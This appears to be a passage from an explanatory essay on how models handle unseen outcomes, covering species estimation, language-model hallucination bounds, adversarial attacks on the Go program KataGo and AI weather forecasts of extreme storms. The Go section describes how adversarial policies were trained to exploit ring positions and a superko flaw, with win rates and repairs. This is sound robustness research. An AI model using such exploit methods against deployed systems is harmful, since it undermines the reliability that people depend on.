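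De Morgan gave no clear justification for his rule. Zabell supplies one, which assumes that neither the order of the catches nor the names of the species matter, so that two records are equally probable whenever they have the same number of species seen once, twice and so on. In 1978 the mathematician John Kingman described every set of probabilities with this symmetry. Zabell treats one of these sets as the standard way to express ignorance about how common the species are, and it leads to the formula with θ.

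Still, the symmetry alone does not require this formula. If θ is fixed in advance, a collector with 1,000 catches gets the same chance of novelty whether forty of her species are represented by a single specimen or none are. She can instead estimate θ from her data. In Corbet's case, a θ of about 151 would produce the 620 species he found and give a 1.6 per cent chance that his next catch is new, a little above the Good–Turing figure. The formula also implies that the chance of something new falls towards zero as observations accumulate. Zabell mentions a rival system, by the philosopher Theo Kuipers, in which it does not. Choosing between them means making an assumption about whether the world will keep producing new kinds of thing, and a short record cannot settle that.

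### "None of the above" and the invention of the wheel

A scientist choosing among theories can also reserve some probability for a theory that nobody has proposed. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony discussed this *catch-all hypothesis* in 1970. Including it makes it hard to update on evidence, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and the catch-all yields no definite predictions.

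Suppose the river town's engineer finds water in a street while the gauge reads low. She assigns a probability of 98 per cent to a burst water main and 2 per cent to "something else". The water then rises to a depth that a burst main would cause only once in 100 cases. If "something else" would cause that depth half the time, its probability jumps to 51 per cent. If it would do so once in 1,000 cases, its probability falls to 0.2 per cent. She has no basis for choosing between these two rates, because "something else" does not specify a cause. The butterfly collector avoids this problem because she asks only whether her next catch will be a new species, and she can estimate how often that happens from her earlier catches.

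The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that scientists compare only the named hypotheses, because the ratio of any two of their probabilities doesn't depend on the catch-all. This would let the engineer choose between a burst main and a blocked drain, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to look for a third cause, which matters more when the river has moved.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King argue that some events cannot have a probability until somebody thinks of them. Nobody could have estimated the chance that people would invent the wheel, because anyone able to describe a wheel well enough to do so would already have invented it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a similar example in 1981 and credited the idea to Karl Popper. Friedman's appeal to bets doesn't solve this problem either, because people can't bet on an event nobody has thought of.

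This is convincing for a named invention, but a historian might still use a count of earlier devices to estimate the probability of "some important new device within a century". That count would be much less reliable than Corbet's because inventions do not come from a fixed source. The wheel made carts and gears possible, whereas trapping one butterfly hardly changes which species live in a forest.

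### When a new outcome joins the list

When people learn of a possibility they had left out, they have to give it some of the probability they had assigned to the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian learning can only do the reverse, removing possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scaling up the rest. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose taking probability from all the old possibilities in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same.

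One of their examples is Columbus, who could foresee reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding an unknown continent. Suppose he had given reaching India a 20 per cent chance, turning back 50 per cent and sinking 30 per cent. If he then heard of a possible continent and gave finding it 40 per cent, the others would shrink to 12, 30 and 18 per cent. Turning back would still be two and a half times as likely as reaching India. If he later learned that no such continent existed, Bayes' rule would restore his original figures.

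Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They define a state of the world by the result that each available action would have in it. Two actions with two possible results give four states, and discovering a third result raises the number to nine. They assume that the discovery does not change how a person ranks gambles over the old results, or plans that differ only in the old states. Anyone who meets these conditions and the usual conditions for maximising expected gain must preserve the old ratios.

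The theory does not determine the 40 per cent. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but a Bayesian has to supply the missing probabilities only once, at the start, while their decision maker has to do so again at every discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) later let people hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover something they cannot yet describe. This resembles De Morgan's extra category, except that the probability comes from the person's own choices rather than from a record of past discoveries.

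The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that learning of a new possibility can rightly change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Somebody then suggests something he had not considered, that they may be planning his surprise party. This should make him less confident of an affair relative to friendship.

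A defender of the rule can answer by describing the outcomes more finely. If the man had given an affair 80 per cent and friendship 20, he might afterwards give an affair 60 per cent, friendship without a party 15, and friendship with a party 25. The rule is satisfied because the ratio between an affair and friendship without a party is still four to one. But he needs to know about the party before he can tell which outcomes the rule applies to. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is attractive under its authors' assumptions, but deny that rationality requires it in general. That seems right, and it limits how much of the repair a model's builders can automate, because someone still has to judge what the new outcome implies about the old ones.

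### Facts that a language model has seen once

Researchers have recently used Turing's count to study language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. These models sometimes produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the count to facts instead of species. The share of facts that occur once in the training text indicates how often new text would contain a fact that the training text lacks. A model that imitates the text faithfully should make statements absent from its training text about as often. If nothing in its data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, nearly all of them will be false, because many more false statements are possible than true ones.

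The argument covers arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which no rule can predict. It does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never met. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

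error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's output and real text contain answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Standard training tends to keep this gap small.

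The theorem has strict conditions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training data contain no errors, there is only one way to write each fact, and questions appear with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing several of these conditions would only add errors. But if the answers followed a pattern instead of being random, a model could do better. The randomness condition has much the same effect as the equal weighting in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

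In the paper's example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The formula guarantees less than that for small datasets. If s is 20 per cent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is zero with 10,000 examples, about 8 per cent with a million, and 18 per cent with 100 million. Also, s is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 1,000 examples cover 100 people, and 20 of those people appear once, then s is 2 per cent. Celebrities whose birthdays come up constantly lower s, and they also make up many of the questions.

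The bound applies to *base models*, which have been trained only to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by using a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and otherwise saying "I don't know". It would be badly calibrated, so the bound would not meaningfully constrain it. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise treats many supposedly inevitable errors as avoidable by saying "I don't know".

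Developers train base models further, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score. They propose stating a required level of confidence in each question and penalising wrong answers to match. At a 90 per cent threshold, for example, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a correct answer. Their proposal changes the objective, which matters because the theorem holds for every algorithm that learns from the same examples, so a better algorithm with the old objective could not get below the bound.

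Two papers from 2026 examine what the bound depends on. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most K statements are true and U are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true. A model that gives any unseen statement some probability will therefore almost certainly produce falsehoods some of the time, whether or not it is calibrated, and can avoid this only by never going beyond its training data.

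Das and Srivastava also show that one version of the 2023 bound, which uses fewer assumptions, guarantees nothing when the training set is large enough. Their replacement avoids this flaw but divides the missing mass by K + 1, so with millions of true statements, the minimum error rate it guarantees is close to zero. Their experiment used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and judges decided whether each new sentence could be a review. The failure rate closely followed the rate of new sentences, but this experiment is very different from testing a modern system's factual claims.

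Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, reject the assumption of equal chances. They note that under it a model could discover almost nothing true, because all unseen statements would be about equally unlikely to be true. Patterns in science make some untested ideas more plausible than others, so they add a "frontier" of statements whose chance of being true lies between two limits, α and β. If both limits are one half, a model exploring the frontier should produce one falsehood for every discovery.

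To test this, the researchers trained two language models to propose chemical formulas, using materials recorded in a database by November 2024. They then tested whether the models could propose materials added to the database later. The training sets were the same size but differed in the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The higher that share, the more of the later materials the models recovered. On unseen materials from the original database, one of the models produced more correct formulas and more false ones as the share rose. The gain in discoveries remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed. It disappeared when the model went through the second-stage training data three or five times, and this repetition made the model less well calibrated.

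The result depends on the choice to count two examples as the same if they contain the same combination of elements. DNA sequences have no such natural grouping, so for a second task the researchers counted a sequence as unique if it shared no more than 150 of its 200 bases with any other. A model trained only on this task recovered far fewer materials, and a larger share of unique sequences no longer helped.

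## Rare positions that defeat superhuman Go programs

The rules of the board game Go determine everything that can happen in a game, so a Go program's list of possible outcomes has no gaps. Yet in 2022 researchers found a kind of legal position that human amateurs handle easily but that made the strongest public Go program lose almost every game. Because the list was complete, the fault had to lie in the games the program learned from, in how it learned, or in the type of network its builder had chosen.

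### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. As *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains, connected stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its *liberties*. A player captures a chain by occupying its last liberty. Most rule sets have a *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position.

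*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo as a successor to DeepMind's AlphaZero that needs less computation to train. KataGo learns only from *self-play*, or games against itself. For any position, its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

KataGo checks these outputs with a tree search, which examines possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition to the tree is a *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how long the program searches. At each of its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

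score = V + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions examined after that move, p is the probability that the network assigned to the move, and α controls how widely the search explores. N is the total number of visits to all moves from the current position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The second term is larger for moves that the search has rarely visited, but it is also proportional to p.

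This makes the search slow to correct a bad network estimate. Suppose α is 1, and the network gives nearly all its probability to one move, but only 1 in 1,000 to the move that would save the game, which it also values 0.1 lower than the favored move. The search will first try the saving move after about 12,000 visits. Even then, it may drop the move again if the network's estimates for the positions that follow are also wrong.

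After the games, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's results and its estimate of winning closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then plays the next games. In idealised versions of self-play, this process provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a real program learns only from the tiny share that its own style of play produces.

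### An opponent trained to find mistakes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It started with random settings, played against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponents were early versions of KataGo without search. Each time it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or one that searched more.

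The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass when passing ended the game in the attacker's favour. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but KataGo won three of them. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost every game against the repaired program, so the researchers repeated the training and got an attacker with a different strategy.

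The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

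The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

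The attacker beat KataGo despite being a weaker Go player. It ranked at about the level of a novice on a public server, and a novice among the authors beat it. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. If the more skilled player always won, this cycle could not exist, and a program that had reached the top through self-play would have little risk of losing to a weak opponent.

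The same attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not played before. These rates are low, but a novice should win none. Wu, writing as polytope in *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, attributed the low rates to the attacker memorising particular sequences of moves that set up the ring against KataGo. People can adapt the plan more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

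### Why a ring causes trouble

Wu offered an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and information from one side of the board must pass through many layers to reach the other. Such a network could count a chain's liberties simply by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if a stone has three liberties to its east and one directly above it, the network passes a total of four to the stone's western neighbour.

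This way of counting works for a chain that branches like a tree, because every branch has an end. On a ring, the count can continue past its starting point and include the same liberties two or three times. If a ring has six liberties and the chain around it has eight, the ring will usually lose the race to capture, but counting around it twice gives twelve, which makes it look safe. A correct count needs a record of the points already included.

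Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them, and found large differences in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they do not establish that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general picture.

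Training puts very little pressure on the network to learn the harder rule because few examples expose the shortcut. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that some rings have enough liberties to survive anyway, so the faulty count still gives the right answer.

### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

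Training KataGo on more examples of these positions did not fully solve the problem. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions containing rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

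In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this repair and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the repaired KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

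| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 91% at 512 visits |
| The same program | Ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more positions | Ring attack | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
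| The same program | Attacker trained without access to earlier rounds | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Nine rounds of defence enabled KataGo to beat nearly all the earlier attackers, provided it searched at least a little. The new attacker won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but rarely won against 4,096. Learning to resist the attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing needed to find them. But the repaired KataGo lost 66 per cent of its games against the original version, so it had given up some ordinary strength.

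The new ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These details hardly matter to a person, who can use the same defence every time by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. KataGo did not generalize from one variation to the next. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu listed ten questions that distinguish one ring fight from another, including how many liberties each group has, whether the ring encloses a secure empty space, and whether the inner group could survive alone. If each question had only two possible answers, there would be 1,024 kinds of fight. An attacker needs to find only one that KataGo handles badly, and training KataGo on that one may not fix its play in hundreds of others.

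The gift attack exposed a separate weakness. KataGo offers the attacker two stones, apparently to take one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The builders had accounted for this rule by training KataGo under it and giving the network an input that marks the moves it forbids. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess was that the same shape often appears in ordinary games, where the rule makes no difference, so the network learned to treat the shape as harmless. At 512 visits, the attack won 91 per cent of games before KataGo trained on examples of it and none of 200 games afterwards.

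### Data, network or search

Too little search is the simplest of the three explanations to check. With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly, whatever its network had learned. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, each at the last point where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a wrong move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but the right move in eight at 500,000. More search hides part of the weakness without removing it, because attackers can adapt. In games against a KataGo with ten million visits, the trap closed about two moves further ahead than in games against one with 1,600. In five positions taken from losses at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

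The vision transformer tested whether the weakness came entirely from the neighbour-to-neighbour structure of convolution. If it had, the transformer should have escaped it, but it lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The test is limited because the transformer received about a fortieth of the training computation of the 2022 KataGo, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design could do better. They also cite a hybrid of the two network types that resisted known ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not completely.

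Their result refutes a narrow version of Wu's account, in which only a convolutional network would make the mistake. It is consistent with the broader version, because a transformer can also learn a way of counting that is right for almost every chain in its training games. A language model may have related difficulties. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-model Go player could tell when a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty. In 1,000 pairs of positions, where one move did this in the first position but not in the second, the model judged both correctly only 14.6 per cent of the time. It was also less accurate for larger groups. The experiment did not concern rings, so it supports only the claim that networks trained in other ways can also have trouble tracking liberties.

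With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself has no incentive to explore plans that neither copy would try, and both copies misjudge rings in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake. One commenter in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that a program might also forget old lessons as it learned new ones, for example by losing its defense against rings in the top left corner while learning to handle rings in the top right. That does not fit the nine-round experiment, in which the training data kept games from every earlier round and KataGo continued to beat the earlier attackers but still failed against new ones.

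As with the river engineer's model, changing one thing at a time helps identify the cause. Training on more ring positions, with the same network type and learning method, corrected the errors those positions covered. The network could therefore represent better judgments than the ones it had first learned, and it is fairly clear that a lack of relevant games was part of the cause. But the new examples corrected too little. Human players rarely see large rings either, yet they can learn the defence from a short explanation. This comparison somewhat favours humans, because someone tells a beginner what a liberty is, whereas KataGo had to work out the strength of groups largely from moves and results. Even so, the learning method is partly at fault, because it needs separate practice for so many versions of one idea.

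The builders' training objective also contributed. It rewards accurate predictions on average over the training games, so it barely penalizes a serious error that occurs in one game out of 1,000. Other methods target worst-case performance more directly, for example by training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might discover plans like the ring attack and train the network to counter them, but they did not test any of these methods.

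### Worst cases and rare cases

A defender of KataGo can reply that none of these win rates measure how it copes with rare events, because the attacker played millions of moves in search of its weakest point, whereas natural events such as floods are not chosen to exploit the flaws in an engineer's model. If one natural game in 1,000 contained a dangerous ring and KataGo lost every such game, it would lose one game in 1,000 to this weakness, compared with 97 in 100 against the attacker. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

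The reply is right about the numbers. An attacker changes how often a rare position occurs and selects the versions its opponent handles worst. KataGo probably does better on the rings that occur in ordinary play, some of which are safe even when counted correctly. A bank or a river town would learn little about its yearly risk from a 97 per cent failure rate in games that an attacker arranged.

The weakness may also appear when nobody is attacking the program. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions occur in human games, though rarely. Wu recalled in *Ars Technica article about go* that a couple of years earlier he had tried ring positions on ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which also had a great deal of trouble with them, although nobody had trained an attacker against those programs. But a person had picked out these positions, so his tests do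 not give a failure rate for natural games either. To measure that, researchers would have to keep one kind of natural event out of the training data and then test the model on real examples of it, as they have done with storms in weather forecasting.

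## AI weather forecasts of storms and heat beyond the training record

In a 2025 experiment, researchers deleted every strong tropical storm from the training data of an AI weather model and had it forecast storms of the highest category. The model still forecast ordinary weather well, but it predicted that the storms would be much weaker than they were. Later studies of record heat and recent cyclones have reported better results for AI models, partly because they tested newer models and partly because many of the events were less new than the word "record" suggests.

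### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. Forecasters set the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell from recent observations. The model then uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to compute the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. It approximates clouds and other processes smaller than a cell, and scientists partly tune these approximations to past weather. But the main equations still hold for a storm stronger than any on record.

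A learned model starts from the same kind of description of the atmosphere, but a neural network takes the place of the equations. FourCastNet, an early model of this type, takes 20 variables at points a quarter of a degree apart and produces their values six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ is its adjustable parameters. Each output becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Training adjusts θ until the outputs match the weather that followed in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

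ERA5 comes from a physics-based model that ECMWF corrects with observations. An AI model trained on ERA5 therefore learns physics indirectly, from examples, and standard training does not force its forecasts to satisfy the equations of physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the best AI models also depend on physics-based ones for their starting conditions and benchmarks.

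Climate scientists use the term *gray swan* for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. A gray swan storm is a known unknown for a network like FourCastNet, because the network can output any air pressure or wind speed even though its training data contain no such storm. Such storms must exist, because the record is short. Meteorological Technology International quotes the climate scientist Pedram Hassanzadeh as saying that the floods from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 were considered a once-in-2,000-years event. A flood that rare has less than a 2 per cent chance of appearing in FourCastNet's 37 years of training data.

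### Deleting the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could learn enough from weak storms to forecast strong ones. To simulate a gray swan, they made known storms new to the network by deleting similar ones from its training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower. Average sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). ERA5 tends to understate storms' strength, so the researchers chose thresholds to suit it. Pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly indicated a storm of Category 3 to 5, and below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours indicated Category 5.

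Each training example is a snapshot of the whole planet at one moment. The researchers made five training sets from the snapshots for 1979 to 2015. Two of the sets left out strong storms from one ocean, to test whether a model could make up for the missing examples by learning from storms elsewhere.

| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
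| Random removal | 25%, none of them with a strong tropical storm | About the same |
| No strong tropical storms | The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Storms stall near 980 hPa or weaken |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | About half as many | Storms there intensify, but less accurately |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | About a tenth as many | Storms there intensify, but less accurately |

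The researchers trained FourCastNet five times on each of the five training sets, from different random settings. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end processors. The main tests used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, so the five models from each training set together produced 5,100 forecasts.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in an article for SIAM News, put its pressure in ERA5 at 960 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from the models trained on full or randomly reduced data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong tropical storms had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa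 for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm at most, with no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

The same happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast started a day before a storm passed the 988 hPa threshold, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would deepen for about a day and then almost stop deepening. When a forecast started a day after the storm passed the threshold, they predicted that it would weaken back towards the range of the training data, although it was still growing. A few of these forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

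The models trained with the same number of snapshots removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full record, so a smaller training set cannot explain the failure. The failure also did not show up in the usual measures of quality. All three groups had similar average errors for global weather, predicted storm paths about equally well, and did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms.

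### Which other storms helped

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the models still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, these models did about as well as models trained on the full data. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

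The training set without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of strong mid-latitude storms, many with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, whereas a mid-latitude storm grows out of the contrast between warm and cold air and has a different wind pattern. Wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa in the tropics, but the relationship is much looser in the middle latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light winds. The training data therefore included very low pressures, but not together with the winds and other conditions of a strong tropical cyclone.

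The range of the training data is hard to define. Checking each variable separately would have placed the Category 5 storms inside it, because the network had seen pressures that low somewhere on the planet, but checking how pressure and wind vary together would have placed them outside.

The missing storms were clearly a cause of the failure, because the same network, trained the same way, did far better when the data included them, even when they came from another ocean. The builders' decision to replace the equations with a network was also a cause, because a physics-based model does not need examples of Category 5 storms. The experiment did not compare learning methods. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but they trained only FourCastNet and tested only one type of extreme weather.

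### The Dubai storm of April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, a later study by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, examined newer models and a storm that nobody had removed from the data. According to the study, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the same square in the AI models' training data.

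*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm of rain from the storm five days ahead. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, predicted when and where the storm would come, but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead.

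These successes suggest that AI models can go beyond their data, and the researchers distinguish two ways a model might do this. In *extrapolation*, it would learn from weaker storms around Dubai and extend the pattern to a stronger one. In *translocation*, it would learn from equally strong or stronger storms in other regions and apply the pattern to Dubai. The hurricane experiment had found no extrapolation from weak storms to strong ones, but some translocation between oceans.

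The Dubai evidence also points to translocation. The storm was unprecedented there because wind and humidity, neither unprecedented by itself, together carried so much moisture north. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type with at least as much rain between 20 and 50 degrees north, even excluding tropical cyclones. The researchers also traced which parts of the input could affect the rain forecast for Dubai. These covered the whole globe in GraphCast and a broad band of latitude in AIFS, so both models could have used information from distant storms in training.

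That analysis shows that the models could have learned from distant storms, but not that they did. The researchers considered it too expensive to retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, as in the FourCastNet test, so they continued training existing models on altered data. The results supported translocation and gave no evidence of extrapolation. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so the case gives no reason to prefer AI models.

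FuXi was trained on the same reconstruction of past weather and still underestimated the rain, so having similar storms in the data was evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues found that the models also did poorly on the heaviest rain in the global data, for two reasons. The data contain few examples of such rain. Neural networks also learn broad, smooth patterns more easily than small, sharp ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*, so they tend to blur the peaks of a storm. Because this bias comes from the learning method, adding more storms to the data may not fix it.

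### Record heat and the choice of score

Researchers disagree most directly about AI forecasts of weather that breaks local records. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues posted the first global comparison in 2025 and published it in *Science Advances* in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found that AI models underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, especially for heat, compared with HRES, the high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues took these results as evidence of a structural limit on extrapolation, but it disputes that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

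Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested *deterministic* AI models, which give a single value for each place and time. These models are usually trained to minimise the average squared error of that value, which they do best by predicting the average of all the possible outcomes. HRES also gives a single value, but it describes one physically possible course of the weather rather than an average.

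Suppose a city's record high is 38 °C. A physics-based model forecasts 40 °C there on ten days, and the city then reaches 40 °C on five of them and 34 °C on the other five. A network that has learned to minimise squared error will forecast 37 °C on all ten days. Its average squared error is 9, compared with 18 for the physics-based model, so it is better by that measure. But on the five record days the physics-based model is exactly right, while the network is three degrees too low. A study that scored only those days would miss the physics-based model's five false alarms. The network would also appear to underestimate the frequency of records, because it never forecasts one.

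This is a good reason not to conclude from such scores that the network has learned less about extremes. It is a weaker defence of the forecast itself, because a city told only to expect 37 °C would have had no warning of a record. A *probabilistic* model avoids this problem by producing many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. In the example, half of them would ideally predict 40 °C.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts from two probabilistic Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for temperatures over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For record heat three days ahead, FGN's score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's and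 GenCast's was 21 per cent better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN.

A standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble closed part of this gap. It reduced the ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16 per cent. It improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by only 14 per cent, which was not enough to match the AI models.

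The results also depend on which record of past weather the forecasts are scored against. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather from which its own forecasts start. These contain 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI advantage became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. When the forecasts were checked against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7 to 19 per cent, though they missed about half the station records entirely. The main finding seems sound for heat in 2022, but its size is uncertain.

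### A local record in a global model

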